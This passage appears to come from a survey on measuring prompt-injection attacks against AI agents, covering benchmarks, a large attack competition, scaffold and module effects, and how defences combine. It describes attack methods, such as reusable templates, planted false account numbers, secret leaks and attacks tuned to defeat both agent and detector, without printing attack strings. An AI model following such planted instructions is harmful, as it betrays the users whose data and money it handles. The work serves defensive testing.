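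One TAP search for a general text took about 2.4 hours, while separate searches for all 80 test scenarios, at 0.6 hours each, would take 48 hours. In the earlier comparison of the two methods, the general texts did just as well on average as the tailored ones. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over several tasks may keep the method from settling on a trick that works for only one. They also point out that the agent's context already contains the tool names and the state of the environment, so the text only has to get the model to use them.

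The success of TAP's general texts on unseen tasks depended on the target model. On Qwen3-4B, they succeeded almost as often in the travel environment as in the three training environments. On GPT-5, they did at least as well on new combinations of tasks and goals within the training environments as on the old ones, but never succeeded in the travel environment. The average success rate of about 21% in the travel environment is not representative of either model, because it combines roughly 42% on Qwen3-4B with zero on GPT-5.

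Hofer and colleagues conclude that the texts for GPT-5 fit the training environments too closely. This is plausible because the texts that worked on GPT-5 mostly looked like part of the user's work, and even a convincing bill would look out of place in a hotel booking. Another possible explanation is that the travel environment is harder to attack, which the plain instruction's near-zero success there suggests. Comparing the general texts with texts tailored to GPT-5's travel tasks would help separate these explanations.

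### What 1.8 million attempts found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest set of human attacks, which comes from a competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records.

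Participants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in data, so the totals include both direct and indirect attacks. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The two kinds of attack had different goals, which may explain part of the gap. Both rates also use a different denominator from the overall success rate of about 3%, which is calculated over all 1.8 million attempts.

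Zou and colleagues found that most successful attacks were closely fitted to one scenario and one model. To find the exceptions, they converted each successful single-message attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked nearly identical attacks that had different goals. The linked attacks formed groups that shared a template. One template, which only required the attacker to fill in the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

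A template that works in half of all scenarios saves an attacker effort, but it is a poor substitute for a search when testing an agent. Participants eventually broke every model in every scenario, so a tester who tried only this template would have wrongly passed Gemini 1.5 Flash in 42% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in about two thirds.

The later competition, which allowed only indirect attacks, had a similar result. Besides the template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues found four others that each worked in three to eight. One skilled participant wrote all the attacks based on the first template and could adjust them to each scenario, so an unchanged string might work in fewer than 21. The most successful strategies also differed between agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top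 three for more than one type of agent.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo's user tasks are short, and an agent can usually plan them from the request alone. For example, to pay a bill stored in a file, it reads the file and sends the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds, and introduces a benchmark in which every task does.

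| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |

AgentDyn combines 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals into 560 scenarios across shopping, software management on GitHub and daily life. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a checkout page may require the agent to log in first, using a code that arrives by email. AgentDojo has few such instructions, so a defence can do well there by ignoring every instruction in external data. In AgentDyn, that defence would stop the agent from finishing its tasks.

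Several defences that had done well on AgentDojo failed for this reason. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any external data. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no user tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so the ASR of zero does not show whether a useful agent could be equally safe.

Meta-SecAlign remained useful, and its ASR rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn. But GPT-4o with no defence had an ASR of 37.8% on AgentDyn, lower than the 47.7% that Debenedetti and colleagues had measured on AgentDojo, so longer tasks do not make every agent easier to attack. A comparison of two models may therefore give different results on different sets of tasks.

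The new benchmark is itself a fixed test. Li and colleagues describe it as small and still far from real settings, and acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the latest models. They used one generic attack text throughout. They told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which removes a safeguard that some commercial agents have.

Benchmarks of agents' usefulness change much faster. Wang, Xiang and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, had two new major versions in July and August 2026. MetaPI lets a tester reuse each new version instead of designing attack scenarios by hand. The system runs the agent on a task, finds text that an outsider could have written, and proposes an attacker goal. It then rewrites the attack for up to 12 rounds and tests it in the original environment.

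MetaPI produced 183 attacks covering 107 of 150 tasks from three benchmarks. With a new search for each attack, the ASR against an undefended DeepSeek agent was 50.0% for consumer apps, 45.9% for customer service and 44.4% for command-line work. These rates vary far less than those of Hofer and colleagues' plain instruction across AgentDojo's four environments. The difference is consistent with much of the unevenness coming from using the same text everywhere, but the agents and tasks differ too much to be sure. MetaPI counts an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call then fails. A language model chooses the attack goals, and MetaPI's developers say such choices are hard to verify fully.

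### From the tested tasks to the others

A single success proves that an agent has a flaw, whichever task exposed it. An estimate of how often attacks succeed on other tasks needs more, and a large number of runs can give false confidence. With 15,000 independent runs, the standard error would be at most 0.4 percentage points. But the runs in the opening example are not independent, because they reuse the same 100 user tasks and 10 attacker goals. If some tasks and goals are easier to attack than others, a better approximation is

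SE² ≈ σ_task² / T + σ_goal² / G + σ_run² / N

T, G and N are the numbers of tasks, goals and runs. σ_task and σ_goal measure how much the success rate varies from task to task and from goal to goal, and σ_run covers the remaining variation. For simplicity, the formula leaves out differences between injection points and interactions between particular tasks and goals.

Suppose that success rates vary by 20 points between tasks and by 20 points between goals. The standard error is then nearly 7 points, almost all of it from having only 10 goals, so more repeats would barely reduce it. With the same 15,000 runs, the tester could instead use 50 goals, three injection points and one run of each combination, which would reduce the error to about 3.5 points. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often an attack works on the same scenario.

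The formula assumes that the tester drew the tasks and goals at random from those the agent will meet. Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can set up and check automatically, and nobody knows how closely these match what people ask for. Based on AutoDojo's figures for GPT-4o-mini, the overall ASR would be about 56% if half of the requests specified everything, 40% left details open and 10% left the action open. If the shares of the first and last groups were swapped, it would be about 74%, with the same agent and the same attack text. AutoDojo suggests that typical users leave a lot open, which would make the higher figure more realistic.

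The evidence that attack texts generalise is strongest within a familiar area of work. AgentVigil's texts kept most of their success on new tasks in the same environments, as did the general texts of Hofer and colleagues. The evidence is much weaker for a new area, where Hofer and colleagues' texts still worked on Qwen3-4B but stopped working on GPT-5.

A low attack success rate is harder to generalise to other tasks than a high one. An attack that succeeds on many different tasks probably exploits something general about the agent, but attacks may fail only because the tester chose goals that the agent easily recognises, as happened with Meta-SecAlign and the unrelated goals. Gong and colleagues say their own rates apply to the selected tasks, the attacks written for them and the number of attempts allowed. A company whose agent has passed a test on email and banking should therefore test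 it again with new attacks before letting it book travel.

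## The same model inside different agents

Two agents built on the same model can respond differently to the same planted text, because the scaffold controls what the model reads and what happens to its tool calls. An outsider who knows which model an agent runs on may still know little about its scaffold.

### How scaffolds differ

Some scaffolds label external data by source. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an experimental security system that tags each piece of text with its origin and a trust level. By default, user requests and messages from other agents get medium trust, while tool outputs get low trust. Later checks examine the agent's next action more closely if the text looks suspicious. A simpler scaffold may have only the chat template's markers. Either way, outsiders rarely see the part of the prompt that contains the labels.

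An agent with memory can carry planted text from one session to the next, as in one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, while an agent without memory starts each session without it. A tester with a new account can't tell what an agent has stored for a long-standing user.

Rules about tools determine whether a hijacked agent can do harm. SafeHarness sorts tools into five risk levels, from read-only to destructive, and blocks the riskiest ones after it detects an attack. It restores them gradually after a run of safe actions. A failed attempt can therefore change how the agent handles the next one, and a tester who doesn't know this may attribute the next failure to the new attack text when the blocked tools caused it.

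Some agents also request several tool calls at once. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents built with two popular toolkits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They suspect that requesting calls together keeps the model from considering the consequences of each one. A tester who reads only the final reply would count such a run as a refusal.

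An agent may use sub-agents even when the user sees only a single assistant. The planted text may then reach only one sub-agent, whose summary the main agent reads. The attack ends there unless the summary includes the attacker's request. If it does, the request reaches the main agent as a message from another agent, to which SafeHarness by default assigns a higher trust level than to a tool output.

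Web agents may read a page's code, a screenshot or both. An agent that reads code can be misled by comments that don't appear in a screenshot, and one that reads screenshots can be misled by a picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, added false promotional claims to the product photo of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi in a test shop and changed nothing else on the page. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%, or in 23% when the product also had a low rating. An agent that reads only text would not have seen the new photo.

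Finally, filters may remove planted text or block the action it causes. In one test from *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 25% of 40 cases with no added defence, and in 2.5% to 20% with each of four defences. Companies seldom disclose which filters they use.

### ClawSafety

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that can read and change a user's files, run code and handle email. Its 120 scenarios cover software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and server operations, with eight scenarios in each area for each of three channels: skill files, emails and web pages. A skill file contains instructions for a certain job, which the agent treats as an operating procedure.

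Each scenario has a mock workspace of 50 to 60 files and a conversation of 64 turns. The agent first answers general questions and reads the files. It encounters the planted text around turn 46 and then writes reports, emails and checklists. These tasks give it many chances to leak a secret or repeat a false account number. An attack counts as a success only if the agent completes the harmful action.

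Wei and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Conartist also attacked, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other scaffolds. Nanobot is a lightweight framework with similar tools, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, which limits network and file access. They ran each scenario three times in each of the seven configurations, for a total of 2,520 runs, and used the majority result of each set of three.

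| Model and scaffold | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
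| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Averaged over the seven rows, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. These averages count Sonnet 4.6 three times. On OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 43.0% for web pages, and the channels rank in the same order for all five models.

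The channels also give the attacker different amounts of access. Someone who controls only external data usually can't supply a skill file unless the user installs one from a stranger. Some email attacks also relied on more than the email. In the finance scenario, a false account number failed when it appeared only in an email, but worked once Wei and colleagues had also put it in meeting notes and other workspace files. The web results are closest to what an outsider could achieve alone.

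Two smaller experiments suggest that other features of an agent's setup matter. On eight finance cases, the attack success rate (ASR) against Sonnet 4.6 was 77.5% after 64 turns of conversation but 50.0% after only 10. A scaffold that often starts a new conversation might therefore give different results. In eight server-operations cases, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace named the user's colleagues, but 19 when it gave only their job titles.

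### Could the scaffold differences be chance?

With Sonnet 4.6 held fixed, the overall ASR was 40.0% on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety belongs to the combination of model and framework. To check whether chance could explain a gap between two scaffolds, we can divide it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

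Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The number of runs implies 120 cases per scaffold. But if each case counts once, according to the result of most of its runs, the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit only 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. Attacks would then have succeeded in 48 of 120 cases on OpenClaw and 35 of 72 on Nanobot, which gives z ≈ 1.2. If the two scaffolds were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time. For NemoClaw, with 33 of 72, the corresponding probability is about 43%.

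Even with 120 cases on Nanobot, a gap that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Treating all 360 runs per scaffold as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Comparing the same cases across scaffolds could be more sensitive, but this requires the result of each case, and the published table gives only totals.

The change in how the channels rank is also weak evidence. On Nanobot, attacks succeeded 15 times out of 24 through email and 12 out of 24 through skill files. On OpenClaw, they succeeded 18 times out of 40 through email and 22 out of 40 through skill files. Chance alone would produce a shift this large about one time in five.

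The differences between models are much clearer. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 48 of 120 cases with Sonnet 4.6 and in 90 of 120 with GPT-5.1, a gap of nearly six standard errors. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between scaffolds. A tester would need about 520 independent cases per scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point gap at these rates.

### Stronger evidence from web agents

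Wang, Li and colleagues tested two web agents, each with the same two models. NanoBrowser has separate modules for planning and navigation, while Browser Use runs a single loop. They ran each combination of agent and model three times for each of 13 kinds of attack in each of 12 product categories, which gave 468 runs with planted text per combination. The table shows the ASR as a share of runs.

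| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% | 55.1% |
| Browser Use | 53.0% | 53.9% | 53.4% |

The two agents had similar average ASRs, but NanoBrowser was less vulnerable than Browser Use with GPT-5 and more vulnerable with Gemini. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the ASR by 27 points on NanoBrowser and by 1 point on Browser Use. The difference between these changes is 26 points, with a standard error of about 8 points if we treat the 156 cases, not the 468 runs, as independent. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger because the cases share 13 templates, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference.

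The experiment doesn't show which part of the agents is responsible, since they differ in much more than the planner. They also failed in different ways. When the planted text asked for something other than a purchase, the attack succeeded in 28% of runs on NanoBrowser and 6% on Browser Use, which often did almost nothing.

### One model in three scaffolds

Lin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in three scaffolds on the same 200 tasks, with simulated tools. The first was ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second added a critic that reviews each proposed action. The third added a memory of skills that the agent reuses and revises. The table gives the share of runs that a judge model labelled unsafe. These runs had no defences, and DeepSeek's thinking mode was off. The figures without an attack are calculated from the published rates.

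| Scaffold | No attack | Planted text in tool outputs | False conversation history | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% | 49.2% |
| With a critic | 36.5% | 47.0% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| With a skill memory | 50.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% | 60.9% |

Lin and colleagues report the last three columns as attack success rates, but the numbers match the share of all runs judged unsafe, whether or not the attack was the cause. Many runs were unsafe without any attack because most tasks in the benchmark are requests that the agent should refuse. In the ReAct scaffold, planted text in tool outputs did not raise the share of unsafe runs. With a critic, it raised the share by 10.5 points, about twice the standard error.

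The agents differ most clearly under attacks that insert a false conversation history. The agent with a skill memory behaved unsafely in 70% of these runs, and the one with a critic in 32%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But an outsider can't normally write to an agent's conversation history, and would first have to get planted text saved there or in memory. Lin and colleagues' full set of defences lowered the averages to 26.4%, 20.2% and 38.0%, and the scaffolds still ranked in the same order.

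### Small averages can hide large effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) has the most careful design of these studies, though it doesn't test planted text. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one with a critic, each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

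A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold splits a question into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the answers. The sub-agents almost never received the answer options for multiple-choice questions. When Gringras restored the options in a follow-up with five models, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from sub-agents working on incomplete questions.

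A sub-agent could lose a user's restriction, such as an instruction to pay only known suppliers, in the same way, and would then be more likely to follow the planted text. It could also lose the attacker's instruction. Gringras did not test either case.

The averages also combine effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras's results therefore don't support the claim that scaffolds generally make models less safe. They are a reason to test each combination of model and scaffold, because a scaffold's average effect doesn't reliably predict its effect on a particular model.

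### Why attack tools need rebuilding

An automated attack tool has to put text where the agent will read it, start the agent, observe what it does, check the result and restore the environment. This may mean editing a file and inspecting a repository for a coding agent, or posting a review and checking an order for a web agent. The search method may be reusable across agents, but the software that connects it to each agent usually isn't. For example, MUZZLE needs access to the traffic between a web agent's scaffold and its model, and AgentVigil needs a benchmark that already specifies where to place its texts.

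The texts may need rewriting too. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 28 combinations of four models and seven frameworks. The attacker could alter a tool, which is more access than outsiders usually have. When the altered tool did the harmful work itself, the attack succeeded in at least 80% of runs in every combination. When the tool only added instructions for the model, success ranged from 0% to 100%. In two runs that the paper examines, the model received the instructions but made the normal tool call.

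Some attacks carry over between agents that use the same model. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attacks developed on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, that also worked on another framework, Pi Coding Agent, with the same model. There, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on one of the paper's two measures for all five software packages tested, and between 46% and 93% of the time on the other. But the attacks were in rule files, which coding agents read as standing instructions. Agents don't normally read emails or web pages that way, so attacks placed there may carry over less well.

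### What a common interface would need

A shared interface would let testers attack many agents without rebuilding their tools each time. Chen and colleagues' platform provides much of this from outside the agent. It imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and offers both the tools that agents call and the screens that web agents use. Testers can reset a service to any saved state, replay a run and check the final state directly, such as whether a payment went through. Building the platform and its benchmark took over 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees.

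The platform controls the agent's surroundings, but explaining a failure also requires information from inside the agent. The interface would have to show what text reached the model after any trimming or filtering, which component blocked an action, and what the agent sent to its sub-agents. It would also have to let testers clear the agent's memory and set how the simulated user responds to approval requests. Finally, it would have to record the model and scaffold versions so that testers could tell whether the agent had changed between runs.

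Even a few of these details, such as a notice that a filter had removed the planted text, would help testers. They would also help attackers, so a company might offer them only in a test account with no real data.

### What a developer's figure means for a customer

When a model developer publishes an attack success rate for an agent, the figure describes the model in the scaffold that the developer used. Wang, Li and colleagues measured a rate of 42% for GPT-5 in NanoBrowser and 53% in Browser Use on the same attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 69% in NanoBrowser and 54% in Browser Use. If a developer published only the NanoBrowser rates, a customer using Browser Use couldn't correct them with a fixed adjustment, because the rate rises for GPT-5 and falls for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

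The published figure can still help a customer choose a model. For example, GPT-5.1 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6 when both ran on OpenClaw. But a model's advantage may shrink in another scaffold. GPT-5 led Gemini by 27 points in NanoBrowser but by only 1 point in Browser Use.

Developers could make their figures more useful by stating which scaffold, tools, filters and approval rules they used, and by giving results for several scaffolds. A customer who gets the model without the developer's filters shouldn't rely on a rate measured with those filters in place.

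The customer also has to test the finished agent with attacks developed against it, because the developer's old attacks may not suit the new scaffold. Attackers can adapt to an unfamiliar scaffold, as GPT-Red did with the vending-machine agent. The customer has reason to search for attacks again after adding a memory, a sub-agent or a new data source, even if the model stays the same.

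## Why a test of one module misjudges the whole agent

Testing one module takes less work than testing the whole agent and shows which part failed, but it can overstate or understate the agent's risk. An attack that works on a module in isolation may never reach it in the finished agent, and modules that look safe alone may fail in combination.

### Tracing an attack from part to part

Wu and colleagues, who built the VWA-adv tasks, also devised the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework to work out how much each component contributes to an agent's weakness. It treats the agent as a graph, with a node for the environment, one for each component and one for the end of the run. The components may include a captioner, which describes pictures in words, and the backbone model, which chooses the actions. An edge from A to B means B reads A's output.

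Each edge e has a weight for the adversarial influence it carries:

λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

Here c is whatever passes along the edge in one run, such as a caption or an action. E is the average over runs in which the attacker may already have interfered with earlier components. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if the attacker did not interfere with any later component. If the environment always responds the same way, AdvIn(c) is 1 when obeying c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. The weight is then the share of runs in which hostile content passes along the edge.

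Suppose that an attacked captioner writes hostile captions in 80% of runs, and that the backbone model follows a hostile caption half the time. The edge from the captioner to the model has a weight of 0.8. The edge that carries the model's actions has a weight of

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

because only 40% of the actions can lead to the attacker's goal. A test of the captioner alone would give 80%, and a test of the model on hostile captions alone would give 50%. Both overstate the danger to this agent. The 0.8 is still useful, because it does not depend on what comes after the captioner. It warns the developer that a more obedient model could double the agent's attack success rate (ASR).

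The gap between a module's results and the whole agent's can be larger in practice. Wu and colleagues attacked the captioner of a GPT-4o agent, using the captioner's weights. The attack made 92% of the captions hostile but succeeded in only 31% of tasks.

### When an added check helps the attacker

Some agents have a component that checks the backbone model's work. Wu and colleagues tested an agent with an evaluator, which reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it completed the user's task. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes advice and the agent tries once more. They also tested a tree-search agent, in which the model proposes several actions and a value function scores them to choose one.

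Each component received a hostile caption to simulate an attacker who could reach it, or a clean caption to simulate one who could not. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Added component | Agent without it | Attacker reaches only the backbone model | Attacker reaches both | Attacker reaches only the added component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

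An evaluator that the attacker could not reach reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 6 percentage points. This is a relative reduction of about 19%, although the paper's introduction gives 23%. In 18% of runs, the evaluator accepted a hostile first attempt, and in another 7%, the second attempt was hostile.

When the attacker also reached the evaluator, the ASR rose to 36%, about 16% higher in relative terms than with no evaluator. The evaluator accepted more hostile attempts, rejected some harmless ones, and wrote advice that led the agent towards the attacker's goal. An attack can also succeed through the added component alone. In the last column, attacks succeeded in 8% of tasks even though the backbone model saw nothing hostile.

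If each rate covers all 200 tasks, chance could explain the differences from the simpler agent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 11-point gap between an evaluator that the attacker can reach and one they can't, because that gap is about 2.4 standard errors. A module-level test that gives the evaluator only clean records would not show this gap and would make the evaluator look like a protection.

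Module-level results can also correct the result of an end-to-end test that used too weak an attack. One defence Wu and colleagues tried asks GPT-4o to describe each picture separately and replaces any caption that disagrees with its description. This reduced the captioner attack's ASR to almost zero. But in an earlier experiment, pictures designed to mislead GPT-4o had produced hostile descriptions 38% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore put the upper bound for a determined attacker at 38%. This figure comes from one method of altering pictures, and a better method could raise it.

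To measure an edge between components, a tester has to see the captions, proposed actions and advice that pass along it, so the framework is of little use to anyone with only black-box access.

### Attacks that fail on the way to the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's request and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Many agents include a search step like this, but tests often skip it by putting a hostile document directly into the model's input.

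Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured what testing one module leaves out, using a shopping assistant they built with three stages. A retriever finds ten products, a reranker reorders them, and a generator reads the top five and recommends three. The language model Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator. The attacker edits the description of a product that the reranker would normally place tenth, and succeeds if the assistant recommends it.

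Yin and colleagues tried seven attacks with two retrievers, one that matched words and one that compared meaning, using 200 shopping requests for each retriever. In one version of the test, the edited product kept its place among the ten candidates no matter how the edit changed its description. In the end-to-end version, the retriever had to find the edited product again. The table gives averages over the two retrievers.

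| Attack | Product still retrieved | Success with retrieval guaranteed | Success end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text overriding the model's instructions | 59% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-Review | 92% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-Reason | 95% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 88% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Three gradient-based attacks, average | 75% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| All seven attacks, average | 79.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

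CORE-Review and CORE-Reason, like TAP, use a language model to rewrite the attack text. On average, about a fifth of the edited products dropped out at retrieval. Products with the fixed override text dropped out most often, because the added text made their descriptions less relevant to the request. When the retriever still found the product, it often gave it a lower rank. The product reached the generator in 69% of cases with retrieval guaranteed and in 21% end to end.

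CORE-Reason did better end to end. Its text repeats the user's request several times, which makes the retriever rank the product higher. A test that guarantees retrieval therefore understates how well this attack works. However, an outsider would have to guess the request before writing the text.

Yin and colleagues emphasise that gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on average in the full pipeline. But these attacks had almost the same success rate when the test guaranteed retrieval, which suggests that they failed mainly because they were weak against this assistant, not because they weren't retrieved.

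With the ten candidates fixed, adding the reranker raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 points, because it moved many edited products up the list. Passing only the top five to the generator then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The TAP attack lost 17 points from that cut and ended up 5.8 points below its success rate with no reranker. The reranker was also more likely to promote an edited product that appeared late in its input, while the generator was more likely to choose one that appeared early. A developer who tested only one stage would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about where hostile text does most harm.

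These figures come from one model and one collection of products, and the assistant had no tools beyond search, so we can't use them to estimate what share of attacks a search step would stop in an agent that reads email. But they show that a test with the document already in place can get the ranking of attacks wrong as well as their success rates.

### Reaching the model is not enough

The opposite shortcut is to test only whether the system retrieves the hostile document. In an earlier end-to-end study, *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) tested a RAG system on 119 questions after adding a document with a false answer to each. With no attempt to improve the document's ranking, the system gave only the false answer 19% of the time and both the false and correct answers another 19%.

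De Stefano and colleagues then applied published methods for making a document rank higher. Most had a success rate of around 40% at best, and some did no better than the plain document. A high rank did not reliably lead to a false answer, because the system usually retrieved correct information too, and the model could base its answer on that instead.

The position of the added text mattered too. RAG systems often split documents into chunks before indexing them. If the added text, which is meant to attract the search engine, is at the start of a long document and the false answer comes later, the two may end up in different chunks. Putting the added text immediately before the false answer raised the average share of false answers from 18% to 27%. A test that ranked whole documents would not detect this problem. An outside attacker also normally doesn't know where the document will be split.

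Adjusting components one at a time also did not reliably make the system safer. De Stefano and colleagues combined settings that had separately given good answers and resisted attacks. The combined system gave more correct answers and fewer mixed ones, but the rate of purely false answers changed little. For the plain hostile document, it went from 19% to 21%.

Zhou and colleagues' results show that one module can improve greatly while the effect on the whole system remains unknown. Without their filter, planted pages reached the top ten search results in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method. With it, they did so in 14% to 16%, a reduction of more than 80%. In a follow-up test, the researchers confirmed no hijacks with or without the filter, so the test cannot show how much this reduction protects the agent. The two small models tested answered at most 52% of ordinary questions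 correctly, so they may have failed to carry out planted instructions because of limited ability.

### Placing the text by hand

Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents that search a real collection of emails. In one set of runs, they guaranteed that the agent would see the hostile instructions. In another, the agent had to find the instructions through search, and the researchers added text to the email to make it likely that the agent would find it. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal over ten user questions and five repetitions.

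| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, text placed | GPT-4o, text found | GPT-4o-mini, text placed | GPT-4o-mini, text found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email all of the user's contacts | 100% | 98% | 47% | 84% |
| Forward the planted instructions to others | 1% | 18% | 83% | 64% |
| Run a harmful program, single agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Run a harmful program, several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

For GPT-4o-mini, placing the text by hand underestimated the attack's success for two of these goals and overestimated it for the other two. The attack may have done better on the first two when the agent had to find the email because the text added for the search included the user's question, which may also have made the email look more relevant to the model. The comparison therefore changes both the search step and the wording. But a real attacker would have to make the same change in wording for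 the search to return the email, so a test without it uses a text that the agent would probably never receive.

The largest difference is between one agent and several. GPT-4o almost never ran the harmful program when it worked alone, but ran it in up to 80% of cases when several agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusted a program from another agent and never saw the email the program came from. They had adapted the attack to the multi-agent system, so the division of work may not explain the whole increase.

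Going by the single-agent results, a tester would have preferred GPT-4o (2%) to the other model (22%), but in the multi-agent system GPT-4o was more than twice as vulnerable as the other model.

### Why separate failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a filter misses 10% of hostile texts and the backbone model follows 10% of them. If the two failures were independent, an attack would get past both 1% of the time. But some texts may be good at deceiving both. For failure rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that both fail is

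P(both fail) = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance in this example is 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent failures. A negative correlation would make it lower than 1%. This could happen if the harmless appearance that gets a text past the filter also makes it less persuasive to the model.

An adaptive attacker looks for texts that defeat both the agent and its detector, which raises the correlation between their failures. Zhan and colleagues did this by minimising a combined loss for the two. Testing each module on a separate set of attacks can't measure this correlation, however many attacks each set contains.

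In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the same picture may have misled an agent at two stages. When a separate captioner described the pictures, the GPT-4o agent carried out the attack about a third as often as the captioner produced a hostile caption. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the ratio was a half, with 38% hostile captions and a 19% attack success rate. The agent also saw the picture in its screenshot, so a picture that misled GPT-4o as a captioner may have misled it again when it chose an action. The two experiments used different methods of altering the pictures, which could also explain the higher ratio.

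Using a different model as the checker may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, two related Llama models did so in 97% of such cases. More accurate models tended to agree more, and some models agreed closely even though their developers had announced no connection. Because the questions were not attacks, the result does not measure shared weaknesses to attacks, but it is a reason to test for them.

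### Defences that interfere with each other

Developers often add several defences in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences, separately and in combination, on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests covered 65 defended configurations and one with no defence, all against the same fixed attacks. The table shows four of the configurations.

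| Defences | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Markers around data, restricted tools | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
| Check on actions, removal of commands | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

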